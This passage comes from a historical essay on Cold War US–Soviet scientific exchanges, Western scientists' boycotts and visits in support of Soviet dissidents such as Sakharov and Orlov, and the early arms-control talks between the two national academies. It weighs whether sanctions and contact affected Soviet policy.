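The Soviet academy mentioned the suspended meetings in December 1980, when it asked the party for permission to discuss arms control with the Americans. In the part of the request that the Bukovsky Archive translates, the academy noted that the American side had broken off the meetings and that an American official saw the new talks as one way to restore them. It did not complain there of any harm to Soviet research.

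Memoirs help somewhat. Doel used them to make up for having few Russian interviews, and the National Research Council cites those of Guri Marchuk, a former president of the Soviet academy, on human rights. But these memoirs cover the lives of scientists and administrators, so historians still largely have to infer what Brezhnev or Andropov thought about losing the exchanges.

### Afghanistan and Poland after the cuts

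Moscow's conduct worsened in the weeks after President Carter's announcement. On 8 January 1980, four days after he spoke, the Politburo decided to exile Sakharov, according to the Bukovsky list. On 23 January it arranged to send more troops to Afghanistan.

NATO's 1980 paper observed that Moscow had become less ready to consider Western opinion when dealing with dissidents. One possible reason is that it had less cooperation left to lose, and so less reason to behave well. The dates are compatible with this explanation, though the Politburo may have been planning the exile anyway.

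| Date | American policy | Soviet or Polish conduct |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | Carter cuts exchanges and grain sales | Moscow sends more troops to Afghanistan |
| April 1981 | Reagan ends the grain embargo but keeps the exchange cuts | The war continues |
| December 1981 | Reagan refuses to renew expiring agreements | Poland has just imposed martial law |
| May to July 1982 | Three agreements expire | Martial law continues |
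| December 1982 to July 1983 | The three agreements remain lapsed | Poland suspends martial law, then ends it |
| November 1985 | The two governments sign a new exchange agreement at the Geneva summit | The war continues |
| February 1989 | Exchanges are expanding | The last Soviet troops leave Afghanistan |

Moscow got its general exchange agreement back more than three years before it left Afghanistan, so it did not have to withdraw to end the sanction. The war itself gave Soviet leaders much stronger reasons to leave, since it had killed more than 13,000 of their soldiers. The CPSU Politburo's *On the measures pertaining to the impending withdrawal of Soviet forces* (1989), in which ministers advised on the last stage of the withdrawal, opened with the growing tension inside Afghanistan.

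The timing looks better for Poland, where the authorities suspended martial law within six months of the last agreement's expiry. But General Wojciech Jaruzelski's government in Warsaw made that decision, and it was under separate American sanctions. It had also outlawed the Solidarity trade union, so it may have suspended martial law because the measure had served its purpose. Washington was punishing Moscow for a policy that another government would have to reverse, so it is hard to say what Soviet compliance would have looked like.

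The earlier cuts had not kept Moscow out of Polish affairs either. On 25 August 1980, almost eight months after the first American cuts, the Politburo decided to set up a special commission on Poland, according to a document translated in Kramer's *Declassified Soviet Documents on the Polish Crisis*. In November, the party ordered a temporary reduction in tourist exchanges with Poland (*Directive from the CPSU Secretariat*, 1980, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Soviet leaders probably feared that tourists would spread Solidarity's ideas. If they were willing to reduce contact with an ally to protect their control at home, losing some meetings with Americans was unlikely to change their conduct.

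### Grain, the Olympics and Gorbachev

The grain embargo was the largest of the sanctions that accompanied the exchange cuts. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, it was to last until Soviet troops left Afghanistan or American policymakers gave it up. Carter extended it in January 1981. Shortly before taking office, Reagan questioned how much it was affecting the Soviet Union, and he ended it that April.

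For the rest of that year, Moscow could buy American grain freely while the exchange cuts stayed in force, and the war went on as before. This is a rough natural experiment at best, because controls on technology exports also remained, but it shows no sign that either sanction was changing Soviet policy.

The Olympic boycott at least got a quick reaction. Papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *Response to campaign against Olympic Games* (2016) show that on 29 January 1980 the Secretariat assigned two propaganda departments to prepare instructions for the Soviet delegation to the International Olympic Committee. It also sent two officials to Lake Placid, in New York State, where the winter games were about to start. Soviet leaders clearly cared about the games, but they fought the boycott with a publicity campaign and kept their troops in Afghanistan. If they would not withdraw to save the Olympics,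 they were very unlikely to do so to save joint research on coal mining.

The exchange cuts lasted through Leonid Brezhnev's final years and the short tenures of Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, and none of the three moved to withdraw from Afghanistan. Soviet policy changed only after Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985, and by then the Americans were restoring the exchanges.

A defender of the cuts could answer that years of isolation helped bring a reformer to power. Bogomolov's memorandum gives this some support, since he told the leadership as early as 1980 that the invasion had done far more harm than good. But the harms he listed were mostly hostile neighbors, lost friends and the arms race. Even if isolation mattered a great deal, the exchange cuts were a small part of it, and no one has found a way to measure their share.

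### When the threat of ending exchanges worked

The threat did work at least once. American exhibitions on subjects such as medicine, architecture and household technology drew about 250,000 people in each Soviet city they visited. Visitors could question the Russian-speaking guides, who were the first Americans many of them had ever met. Richmond recalls that every time the cultural agreement came up for renewal, Soviet negotiators tried to get rid of the exhibitions, or at least reduce the number of cities. When they refused to back down in the early 1970s, the American ambassador told Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko that there would be no agreement without exhibitions, and the exhibitions continued.

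Washington was asking for something much smaller than a retreat from Afghanistan. It also made the threat before carrying it out, specified what Moscow had to do, and could prove that Moscow had done it. The cuts of the 1980s had none of these features. Henry Kissinger had hoped that cooperation would create what he called "incentives for restraint", a phrase that geohistory.today's *Book Review of From Pugwash to Putin* takes from Gerson Sher's history of the exchanges. All eleven agreements were in force when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, so the incentive had already failed to restrain Moscow. The record on Afghanistan does not support the review's claim that threats to withdraw cooperation gave Washington the upper hand until 1991. The review is a student's summary with some obvious mistakes, including a Nixon–Brezhnev summit in Beijing.

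The US academy's terms were especially vague. Dickson (1980) reported in *Nature* that the academy's council hoped the circumstances behind the suspension would "soon change" so that it could restore the full program. The council also saw no long-term benefit in adjusting exchanges to "every political action and reaction". A Soviet official could have told from this that the Americans were upset and reluctant, but not exactly what Moscow had to do to get the full program restored.

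The people who lost trips were mainly scientists and research administrators, who might not have been able to change Soviet policy. A handful of party leaders had decided on the invasion. Apirion concluded from his visit that in Soviet science the commissar, "not the Scientist, is supreme". If he was right, pressure on scientists was a very indirect way to influence the Politburo.

### Earth scientists who kept working

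In some fields cooperation continued, so the cuts put little pressure on Moscow. By 1980 the environmental agreement had produced geological fieldwork in Central Asia, research cruises in the Pacific, a comparison of Lake Erie with Lake Baikal and a project that tracked marine animals across the Arctic. Doel finds that this work flourished in the 1980s. Later in the decade, Americans and Soviets studied the newly discovered ozone hole together, and in August 1991 a Soviet weather satellite carried a NASA instrument that mapped ozone.

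She shows how individuals kept one project going in the worst year. John Imbrie of Brown University, who led a group studying ancient climates, had accepted an invitation to a summer 1980 symposium in Siberia. After the invasion, he polled his colleagues on whether to go. One refused on principle and feared for his safety, and another wanted to make a small personal protest. Others were more worried about anti-Soviet propaganda at home or about sliding back into a cold war. The State Department unofficially offered them a way out, but four of them went.

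Doel's explanation is that scientists and organizers had spent the previous twenty years building trust, working out procedures and finding informal ways around official obstacles. In her dissertation, she gives much of the credit to mid-level researchers, whose energy kept the projects productive. Gorbachev's opening of the Soviet Union also helped, but she does not think it explains everything.

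Her evidence makes it harder to believe that the cuts punished Soviet science as a whole, but it is less reliable on the years when the cuts were deepest. In 1982, American participation in the environmental agreement was less than half its 1979 level. The climate scientist Michael MacCracken remembered the 1980s as the "good old days" in an email to Doel, but he may have been thinking mostly of the years after 1985. Earth scientists also had unusually good reasons to persist, because they had to go to the Soviet Union to study places such as Lake Baikal.

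### The argument that contact changed the Soviet Union

Several people who have assessed the exchanges focus more on how contact affected the Soviet Union than on the effects of the cuts. If they are right that contact influenced the country, the West gave up a means of influence when it reduced the visits.

Richmond's version of the argument is the boldest. More than 50,000 Soviet citizens came to the United States under the cultural agreement between 1958 and 1988, and he thinks their experiences prepared the way for Gorbachev's reforms and the end of the Cold War. In its 2004 history, the National Research Council similarly claims that scientific cooperation "undoubtedly contributed to the eventual unraveling of the Soviet Union". Olga Krasnyak, a scholar of diplomacy, is more cautious and gives scientific and technical exchanges "partial credit" for the transformation of world politics.

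In Richmond's account, a Soviet visitor first sees that ordinary Americans live far better than the Soviet press has led him to believe. He then starts to doubt what the press tells him about other things, and to compare Soviet life with what he now considers normal. He takes these doubts home, where he may rise to an influential position or simply talk to friends. When a leader who wants reform comes to power, such people are ready to advise him and carry out the reforms.

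According to the National Research Council, Soviet researchers who saw open debate and rigorous peer review in the West began to wonder whether authoritarian government was compatible with scientific progress. In the 1980s they also saw personal computers in ordinary Western offices and laboratories. Schools in the Siberian science city of Akademgorodok had only a few computers, which parents had diverted from the academy's computer center, choosing machines that nobody would miss during inventories.

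Richmond's best example is Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of four Soviet students at Columbia University in 1958. Yakovlev told Richmond he had spent most of his time in the library, reading more than 200 books he could not have read at home. He later became the main promoter of glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, and attended five summits with Reagan. Oleg Kalugin, a young KGB officer who was at Columbia with Yakovlev, eventually called the exchanges "a Trojan Horse in the Soviet Union".

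Krasnyak puts more weight on personal trust between scientists, diplomats and leaders. She describes a conference in Philadelphia in September 1985 at which Soviet scholars discussed missile defense and other disputes with Americans. But Jonathan Dean, an American participant, reported that the Soviet guests mostly argued their government's position and the Americans could not persuade them that Reagan's missile defense program was defensive. The two sides may have come to understand each other better, but Dean's report contains no sign that anyone changed their mind.

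Gerson Sher's history, *From Pugwash to Putin* (Open Road Media), collects the broadest testimony, from 63 scientists, program managers and officials. Sher worked on the interacademy program from 1973 and later managed cooperation with the Soviet Union at the National Science Foundation. He ends the book by asking whether the programs achieved their aims but gives no simple verdict. Charbonneau (2020), in *Capturing the human side of Cold War science*, admires the book but finds no clear argument in it, since Sher leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Talk*, Sher said at a launch event that science and international policy "need each other more than ever". His remark supports cooperation but doesn't establish how much the exchanges changed Soviet politics.

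### How well the argument holds up

These assessments are less independent than they look. Sher interviewed Richmond, and the National Research Council cites Richmond's book and ran one of the programs it was judging. Krasnyak worked from the papers of Jack Matlock, an ambassador who had promoted exchanges throughout his career. All of them may be right, but their agreement partly reflects the shared views of people who had spent years working on exchanges.

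The witnesses are also a selected group. American Diplomacy's *New Book Demonstrates How Cultural Exchange Programs Helped to Raise the Iron* (2003) describes Richmond's study as drawing on interviews with participants and on his own and other organizers' experience. Charbonneau warns that Sher's book may have a positive bias for the same reason. Visitors who went home, told nobody about the trip and stayed loyal to the party would be unlikely to appear in either book, and there may have been thousands of them among the 50,000. However, the KGB screened travelers and let out those it considered reliable, so if even some of them came back with doubts, contact may have affected those individuals strongly.

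Richmond interviewed Kalugin in 1997 and Yakovlev in 1998, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In hindsight, a former official could easily trace his later views to a year he had spent in New York as a young man. Yakovlev was still a convinced communist when he went home from Columbia, and he later spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Richmond heard secondhand that Yakovlev said the year at Columbia had meant more to him than the ten in Canada.

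Reports written at the time are less open to hindsight. Hester (2016), in *Cultural Ambassadors*, read the confidential reports that American academics wrote after returning from the Soviet Union. She found that their time there mostly strengthened their belief in American superiority. They were eager to spread American values in the early years, stopped when the public turned against the Vietnam War, and resumed only at the end of the Cold War. They therefore did the least to promote American values in the 1970s, when exchanges were growing fastest. This weakens the argument that American visitors helped cause Soviet change, though Soviet visitors to the United States could still learn from what they saw for themselves, such as a Texas supermarket.

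Soviet citizens could like a foreigner without believing him. Hester describes how James Billington, a Harvard historian, shared a bottle of Cuban rum with three Soviet academics on the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1961. They assured him that they liked him personally, but one remarked that it must be sad to live in an imperialist country. The first Soviet exchange students to see an American supermarket thought their hosts had set it up to impress them.

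Soviet scientists also did not need exchanges to start questioning the system. The physicist Yuri Orlov was speaking out by 1956, two years before the first exchange agreement. The National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020) credits him and other dissident scientists with helping to create the conditions for Gorbachev's reforms. Gorbachev did not visit the United States until December 1987, when the reforms were well under way.

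Richmond's leading examples are not scientists. Yakovlev studied modern American history and politics at Columbia, and Kalugin was there to learn how to pass as an ordinary student. A third, Nikolai Sivachev, studied Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and later arranged for American historians to lecture at Moscow State University. American policy after 1980 could have cut back the meetings on lasers and coal mining without affecting the kind of visit that shaped these men.

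Exchanges also ran for more than 25 years before any reform they might have caused. During that time the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan and imprisoned many of its critics. Richmond can reasonably reply that the process was slow because young visitors needed decades to reach positions of power, and Yakovlev's career fits that account. But a theory that allows for such a long delay is hard to test, because it would have looked just as plausible in 1975 whether or not reform followed.

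The long delay also limits how much the cuts could have hurt the West. Any visit to America that helped shape Gorbachev's first reforms almost certainly took place before 1980. If a typical visitor needed 25 years to become influential, those who missed their chance to visit between 1980 and 1985 would have gained influence between about 2005 and 2010, after the Communist Party had lost power.

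## Dissident scientists: boycott or contact

Even if exchange visits slowly changed the Soviet Union, scientists in labor camps could not wait 25 years to benefit. In May 1978 a Soviet court sentenced the physicist Yuri Orlov to seven years in a camp and five in exile. Orlov had founded a group in Moscow to check whether the government was keeping the human-rights promises of the Helsinki Accords, which 35 countries had signed in 1975. That July another court gave Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist who wanted to emigrate to Israel, thirteen years for treason and espionage. In January 1980 the government exiled Sakharov to Gorky. Many other cases were less famous, and the American Physical Society alone was following about 60 in the Soviet Union.

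Foreign scientists had two theories of how to help. In a boycott, they would withhold something Soviet officials valued, such as visits by famous Americans, until the officials freed the prisoners. Through contact, visitors could raise cases with officials and bring news to isolated colleagues. Officials would also have more reason to avoid ill-treatment, because foreigners would hear about it. The theories conflict because a full boycott ends the visits that contact requires, and scientists who visit unconditionally can't use their visits as leverage. Many scientists looked for a compromise.

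### Why some scientists stopped cooperating

Paul Flory, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Stanford, gave the U.S. Congress some of the best evidence that boycotts bothered Soviet officials. He had sent protests about the treatment of scientists to Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet academy, and heard nothing back. On 13 July 1978 he wrote again, warning that he might withdraw from a large meeting in Tashkent, where he was due to give the opening lecture. This time people telephoned from Moscow to plead with him. The Soviet academy's first vice president came to see him at Stanford with a Soviet "observer" and offered "all conceivable inducements" to attend. But the vice president would not help the imprisoned scientists, so Flory stayed away, as did seven other Americans invited to give main lectures.

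The Soviet academy clearly wanted Flory in Tashkent, but the academy vice president who came to persuade him could not or would not offer the one thing Flory asked for. The courts and the KGB had imprisoned Orlov, and the vice president may have had no say in the matter.

Flory also worked with Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky, the informal group behind the 2,400 American pledges, which later added Sakharov to its name. By 1979, 400 French and 100 Australian scientists had taken similar positions. The American total overstates the number on a strict boycott, because signers could pledge either to withhold cooperation or to limit it drastically. A Soviet radio commentator attacked the group, and in April 1979 five members of the Soviet academy signed a long article in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, accusing Americans of obstructing cooperation. Flory took this as a sign that the pledges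 were having an effect. He may have been right, but an angry article was easy for Moscow to publish, and Orlov and Shcharansky remained imprisoned.

Some boycotts were deliberately narrow. In October 1977 the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society with more than 40,000 members, resolved not to cosponsor or cooperate with any meeting held in the Soviet Union. The pledge that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed for Sakharov applied only to official exchanges and exempted personal contacts, the mailing of papers, and talks on war and peace.

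Anthony Ralston, a former president of the computing society, also challenged the defenders of contact. He said he had never seen even anecdotal evidence that quiet diplomacy in a business-as-usual atmosphere had helped a persecuted scientist.

David Apirion, the microbiologist who spent a night in a Soviet jail in 1980, had made contact much more publicly. According to Doel, he visited refuseniks and raised their situation at the beginning of a lecture in Kyiv. He never took part in an exchange again. He argued that Soviet science was organized to maintain secrecy and control, so visitors could learn little of value from it. The fusion program's records show that visitors did learn valuable things, at least in that field.

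His trip can be read as evidence for or against contact. The police jailed him for doing what defenders of contact hoped visitors would do, and few scientists would want to go through the same thing. But he could speak up for refuseniks before an audience in Kyiv only because the interacademy program had sent him there.

### Turchin and Handler

Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist, had led Amnesty International's Moscow group before he emigrated to the United States. In the January 1980 issue of *Physics Today*, he and Philip Handler of the US academy argued about whether Western scientists should attend a Scientific Forum in Hamburg the following month. The governments that signed the Helsinki Accords had planned the forum, and Handler was to lead the American delegation.

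Turchin pointed out that in the 1975 accords the West had recognized the postwar borders in Europe, and Moscow had promised in return to respect human rights. Soviet authorities then arrested more than 20 of the people monitoring that promise, and the West did nothing serious about it. If leading scientists now came to Hamburg under the same accords, he thought, they would signal that they accepted the arrests. He welcomed even a mild protest resolution at an ordinary scientific conference, because scientists would have held the conference anyway. But the Hamburg forum was a political event, and he expected Moscow to treat the mere fact that it took place as a victory.

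Handler replied that the delegates could confront two dozen senior Soviet scientists in Hamburg, with Eastern European delegations listening. He told Congress that the accords contained no penalties, so meetings like this one were the only opportunity to hold the Soviet side to its word in person. "If we stop talking, we will have given up," he wrote. But he was glad that some Americans were boycotting. He thought they "arm" the delegates, who could then truthfully tell Soviet officials that American scientists were running out of patience.

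If Handler was right, boycotts and visits depend on each other, because boycotters make the warning believable and visitors deliver it. This works only while both groups are reasonably large. If everyone stays home, nobody is left to explain what the Soviet side must do to get them back.

The forum opened less than a month after Sakharov's exile. Forty-nine Western delegates cabled Soviet leaders to ask for his release. According to a *Chemical and Engineering News* report in the hearing record, the Soviet delegation apparently had orders to bring home an agreement, while the Western scientists preferred no agreement to one that left out human rights. After an all-night session, the Soviet delegation accepted a statement that respect for human rights was a foundation of scientific cooperation. *Nature* noted that the statement did not mention Sakharov.

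Turchin had predicted that protesters would get a very mild resolution, if any. They did somewhat better by attending the meeting and refusing to sign, but the statement freed nobody. Handler himself had gone to Hamburg with "precious little hope" that the Soviet side would listen.

### What refuseniks asked visitors to do

Two American physicists, Bernard Cooper and John Parmentola, asked refuseniks what they wanted. The Soviet government had denied them visas for an international conference that refuseniks held in Moscow in December 1978, but let them in two months later. In their report, which is also in the U.S. Congress hearing record, they put the number of refusenik families in Moscow at about 200, including 25 families of scientists. Most of these scientists had lost their posts and kept up their research through weekly seminars in one another's apartments.

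Dissident scientists depended on visitors partly because the mail was unreliable. In 1979 the American Physical Society sent the physicist Yuri Golfand 50 issues of *Physical Review Letters*, a leading journal, but only seven arrived.

The refuseniks wanted American visitors to meet official Soviet scientists as well as refuseniks, and to press the administrators who could help with someone's application to leave. Cooper and Parmentola brought back a list that matched refuseniks with the officials responsible for them. The list included the rector of Moscow State University, where Irina Brailovsky had worked as a computer scientist. The authorities refused to let her emigrate, saying she knew secrets, and the rector admitted that he had not signed a letter stating that her work involved none. An American visitor could ask him in person to sign it. Everyone Cooper and Parmentola talked to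 thought this sort of pressure was very effective, though their report does not name anyone freed as a result.

The refuseniks seem to have wanted the exchanges to continue, but with conditions attached. They were upset that the US academy had signed a new exchange agreement only days after Soviet authorities canceled a visit to Shcharansky by his mother.

Max Gottesman of the Committee of Concerned Scientists, which had 4,000 American members, proposed that American scientists respond to specific cases of Soviet interference and continue all other exchanges. If Soviet officials denied visas to some members of a delegation, the rest should stay home. If they replaced an invited scientist with a politically reliable substitute, the Americans should turn the substitute away, even if it meant canceling the exchange. He testified that such responses had already persuaded Moscow to let some scientists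 attend conferences or emigrate. He gave no names, so his claim is hard to check, but Soviet officials would at least have known why each exchange was canceled and how to avoid another cancellation.

Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, made a similar case for contact in 1983. According to a State Department memorandum in the Reagan Library, she urged American embassy officers in Moscow to extend the atomic energy agreement so that visiting physicists could keep raising their concerns. The department was recommending renewal, so it had an obvious reason to quote her. Still, she knew her husband's situation better than almost anyone and would have had little reason to ask for the visits if she thought they were hurting him. Her request concerned one agreement, covering the fields in which Sakharov had made his name, and does not show that she opposed every boycott.

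Reagan renewed the agreement, but Sakharov stayed in Gorky. In 1984 Soviet authorities confined Bonner there as well, so she could no longer carry news between her husband and foreigners in Moscow.

### What Sakharov said about boycotts

Sakharov praised at least one boycott. After the computing society passed its resolution in 1977, he remarked that it had "hit exactly the right nail", according to Ralston's secondhand report. The resolution only stopped the society from helping to run meetings in the Soviet Union and did not tell members to cut off Soviet colleagues. In January 1980 Ralston felt sure, though he had no way of knowing, that exile had not changed Sakharov's mind.

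Sakharov's appeal from exile, *The Responsibility of Scientists* (1981), was more general. According to the *Editor's Note* (1981) that introduces it, he sent it to a conference held that May at Rockefeller University in New York in honor of his sixtieth birthday, and Handler was one of the speakers. Sakharov hoped that "carefully thought out and organized actions" in defense of victims of repression would make their lives easier. A boycott, a petition or a well-planned visit could all fit that description.

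His friend Andrei Tverdokhlebov, a physicist who had left the Soviet Union nine days before the congressional hearing, was just as flexible. The chairman asked him whether Americans should cut off all scientific contact or keep as much as possible. Tverdokhlebov answered that the main thing was for Americans to keep supporting human-rights activists, and that he trusted them to find the best methods.

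Supporters of a boycott and supporters of contact can both quote these statements. Sakharov approved of a limited boycott and wanted foreign scientists to act. He did not call for a total break in these statements, and his wife's 1983 request would be hard to reconcile with one.

### Did threats work better than boycotts?

The most promising case for a threat dates from 1973, when the Soviet press was attacking Sakharov and 40 members of the Soviet academy had signed a statement against him. On 8 September Handler cabled the academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, warning that harassing or detaining Sakharov would have "severe effects" on relations between the two countries' scientists. In a longer message he explained that cooperation depended on American volunteers, who would be very hard to find if Sakharov lost his freedom.

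Sakharov remained at liberty for more than six years. Handler later thought the cable had given him "some small measure of protection". This is believable because the first of the eleven agreements were new and the Soviet government stood to lose a lot. Handler also said that Sakharov's standing as a physicist had protected him. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had visited the Soviet Union many times since 1932, thought that even the exile was relatively lenient, and that Soviet leaders may have been placating Sakharov's supporters among their own scientists more than his friends abroad.

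Turchin believed that the boycott pledges had also saved "some unknown number" of people from arrest. That could be true, but there is no good way to test it, because people spared arrest by such a threat usually never find out.

In 1980, days after Moscow exiled Sakharov to Gorky, 29 physicists at Harvard and 56 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology telegraphed Aleksandrov. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent* reported that they warned exchanges would "inevitably" deteriorate seriously unless Moscow reversed its decision. The exchanges did deteriorate, but Sakharov stayed in Gorky for almost seven years.

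One likely reason is that the threat had lost most of its force. By the time the physicists sent their telegram, Carter had already cut the exchanges over Afghanistan. Herman Feshbach, the president of the American Physical Society, told the U.S. Congress that hard-liners seemed to be gaining power in Moscow and that they cared less about scientific cooperation. American scientists therefore had less leverage, and a boycott by a few thousand of them would add little to the grain embargo. Feshbach did not oppose boycotts on principle, and his own group had canceled a trip in 1978 because of Orlov and Shcharansky.

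The demands also differed. In 1973 Handler wanted Soviet leaders to leave Sakharov alone, which they could do without visibly giving way. In 1980 the physicists wanted them to reverse a decision known worldwide. Representative George Brown, who chaired the hearing, saw this difficulty and urged Americans to find ways for Moscow to release Sakharov without being humiliated. He also proposed a one-year halt to most official scientific travel, which would have made the confrontation more public.

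Threatening a boycott therefore probably did more good than carrying one out, though the evidence is thin because there was only one apparent success, and several other things could explain it. American scientists also could not have kept making threats forever without sometimes following through. Once the academy moratorium began, their remaining leverage was the promise to end it, which would work only if Soviet leaders wanted the symposia back more than they wanted Sakharov kept quiet.

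### The academy's decision in 1985

According to the National Research Council, the council of the US academy thought by 1985 that its channel to the Soviet academy had weakened too much to offer a realistic hope of effective help in human-rights cases. Individual visits had continued, as had the security talks that the academy's council exempted, but evidently neither was a good substitute for regular dealings between the two academies. After considerable internal debate, the academy's council decided to resume broad cooperation while Sakharov was still in exile.

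The council had suspended the meetings to protest Sakharov's treatment, and now it was restoring them even though he had not been allowed to return home. A critic could fairly call this a retreat. The council argued that the moratorium had not freed Sakharov and was making it harder to help anyone else.

But the US academy got little from the Soviet academy after 1985, which suggests that it had not lost much influence. The Soviet academy gradually began to answer questions about particular scientists, usually with discouraging news. Its leaders would intervene only for people who had worked for the academy, who made up fewer than 10 percent of the scientists on American lists. They often said that a refusenik had once known state secrets, yet the government had no rule on how long such a person had to wait before leaving.

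In private, Soviet academy officials told American visitors that they would like all the refuseniks to leave, since they contributed nothing to Soviet science. The Americans replied that refuseniks wanted to leave because nobody would let them contribute. If the officials meant what they said, they wanted the same outcome as the Americans but could not bring it about. In that case, friendlier relations with them would not have helped many refuseniks leave between 1980 and 1985. A boycott had the same weakness, because it punished an academy that did not control the prisons or the exit visas.

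### Why the prisoners and refuseniks got out

The three best-known prisoners were all free by the end of 1986. Shcharansky left in February in an East-West prisoner exchange. Orlov left in October under a deal between Washington and Moscow that also settled the cases of an American journalist and an accused Soviet spy. Mervis reported in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists* that Gorbachev decided on 16 December to let Sakharov return to Moscow and continue both his science and his human-rights work.

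The academy moratorium is a poor explanation for Sakharov's release. The academy had decided to resume cooperation the year before, so Gorbachev did not have to free Sakharov to get the symposia back. Renewed contact fits the order of events better, but there is no sign that any visiting scientist persuaded Gorbachev.

Gorbachev's aims explain much more. He wanted better relations with the West, and he needed educated people at home to support his reforms. His three predecessors, who had no such program, kept Sakharov in Gorky through five years of protests, boycotts and private appeals. The terms of the release also support this explanation. If Gorbachev had only wanted to stop foreign complaints, he could have sent Sakharov abroad, as he did with Orlov and Shcharansky. Instead, he let Sakharov return to Moscow and resume criticizing the government.

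Foreign scientists probably increased what Gorbachev stood to gain by releasing Sakharov. Years of telegrams, boycotts and birthday conferences had kept Sakharov famous, and activists told Mervis that his release could improve relations with Soviet scientists around the world. Boycotters and visitors had both contributed to that fame, but it had not freed him under Brezhnev, Andropov or Chernenko.

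The emigration of 1987 and 1988 was too large for scientists' campaigns to explain. By 1988 thousands of refuseniks a year were getting permission to leave, and most of them had never appeared on a list at the US academy. The government had changed its general policy. At a Moscow press conference with the head of the US academy, the Soviet academy's president acknowledged that his country's human-rights record was unsatisfactory. According to the National Research Council, he was the first Soviet official to do so publicly, and his statement was probably the most significant direct effect of the US academy's stand on human rights.

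The two academies could hardly have held that press conference while still avoiding each other, so contact deserves some credit for it. But by then the admission matched what the government was already doing. The National Research Council also places Sakharov's return at about the same time, although he had already been home for more than a year. The press conference therefore looks more like a result of the new policy than a cause of it.

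Campaigns for individual scientists may have done more. The computing society began sending letters and telegrams on Turchin's behalf in 1975, and he got permission to leave in 1977, though Ralston admitted that he could not tell how much the letters had helped. The physicist Mark Azbel also left in June 1977, after four and a half years of waiting and several protests from the American Physical Society. Aleksandrov had answered one of the protests by cabling that Azbel did not work for the academy. Both men got out while the exchanges were close to full strength, so neither case required a general boycott.

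### Refusing as a matter of conscience

Many scientists who stayed home would have done so even if they had known it would free nobody. The KGB decided which Soviet scientists could travel, and secret police often accompanied them. Flory and four other Nobel laureates wrote in reply to *Pravda* that this had "corrupted the very concept" of cooperation. A scientist can reasonably decline to take part, just as someone might refuse to do business with a firm that mistreats its workers. Sakharov had some sympathy for this view. In 1981 he wrote from Gorky that he was always bothered by whether his actions were useful, and that he was inclined to rely only on moral criteria and free thought.

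The best objection is that refusing also hurts other people. An American who cancels a trip loses some research and an interesting journey, but a refusenik may lose his only chance that month to see a foreign colleague. Weisskopf told the U.S. Congress that many of the Soviet scientists who took part in exchanges quietly sympathized with the dissidents, and they would lose something as well. Anyone who refuses for the prisoners' sake therefore has a reason to find out what the prisoners and their friends want, even if the decision is finally personal.

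A scientist could also choose to go for reasons of conscience. Feshbach wanted exchanges to continue, provided Americans made their disapproval explicit. A visitor who did so in Moscow or Kyiv was also refusing to carry on as usual, and was taking a greater risk than someone who signed a pledge in California.

One person's refusal is easier to defend than a moratorium that applies to everyone. When Handler told a colleague that he would not make the trip, the colleague could still go, but the council's suspension of the laser conference in Arizona also made the decision for Americans who wanted to attend. The council needed a stronger justification for that, and it could not point to any prisoner whom the moratorium had helped. Its one argument that did not depend on results was that the US academy had elected Sakharov a foreign associate and 40 members of the Soviet academy had denounced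 him. An institution in that position can justifiably refuse to hold joint events with the other academy for a while, provided that its members can still visit whom they like.

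## Arms-control and crisis contacts between scientists

The US academy's moratorium never covered talks on nuclear weapons, and by June 1980 the academy was asking Soviet scientists to talk about disarmament. Critics of the cuts warned that the West was cutting off contacts it might need in a crisis. The arms-control talks are a good test of that warning because participants say the talks changed Soviet policy.

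### How the academy's security talks began

The council exempted the talks because it considered them of the highest importance, according to the National Research Council. Leading members of both academies had grown more afraid of nuclear war as relations worsened, and the council evidently did not want its protest over Sakharov to hinder efforts to reduce that danger. The talks also carried less risk of technology transfer than a long stay in a laboratory, since the participants planned to discuss policy rather than do research together.

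In May 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences created the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), a 16-member group led by Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology. The Americans proposed talks twice that summer, and the Soviet academy then asked the Communist Party for permission. In its letter, translated by the Bukovsky Archive, the Soviet academy reported that the US academy's foreign secretary saw the talks as "one way to restore bilateral meetings between scientists" and that CISAC wanted to send recommendations to the two governments "without giving them excessive publicity".

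Moscow was hearing in 1980 that security talks might help bring back the symposia, and this message may have weakened the protest over Sakharov. But the letter is a Soviet account of what an American said, and the Soviet academy had good reason to make the talks sound attractive to the party.

On 16 December 1980 the Central Committee Secretariat, which ran the party's daily business, approved preliminary talks in Moscow in January 1981. All five secretaries listed in the record voted in favor. They told the academy to clear its delegates' names and instructions with the Foreign Ministry and the party's science department, then submit them for the party's approval.

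The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982, weeks after Reagan responded to the crisis in Poland by refusing to renew the expiring exchange agreements. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet academy who also ran the Soviet fusion program, became head of the Soviet group that year. In a 1997 interview with Russian Peace and Democracy, Velikhov said that the groups met twice a year and that he thought 1983 had been the most important time.

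Early in 1983 Velikhov discussed a ban on antisatellite weapons with Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist on CISAC. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who then chaired the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), writes in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that he thinks the discussions helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing these weapons in August 1983. The treaty it proposed at the United Nations that month drew substantially on a draft that Garwin had helped write. This is the clearest case of CISAC influencing Soviet policy, and it happened under Andropov, well before Gorbachev's reforms. The similarity between the drafts suggests that Soviet officials had read the American one, but they may have stopped testing for other reasons, since they also wanted to discourage American weapons in space.

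### Velikhov's committee and missile defense

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was to shoot missiles down in flight, partly with weapons in orbit. Many physicists thought the other side could defeat such a system with cheap countermeasures such as decoys and would build more missiles to be safe.

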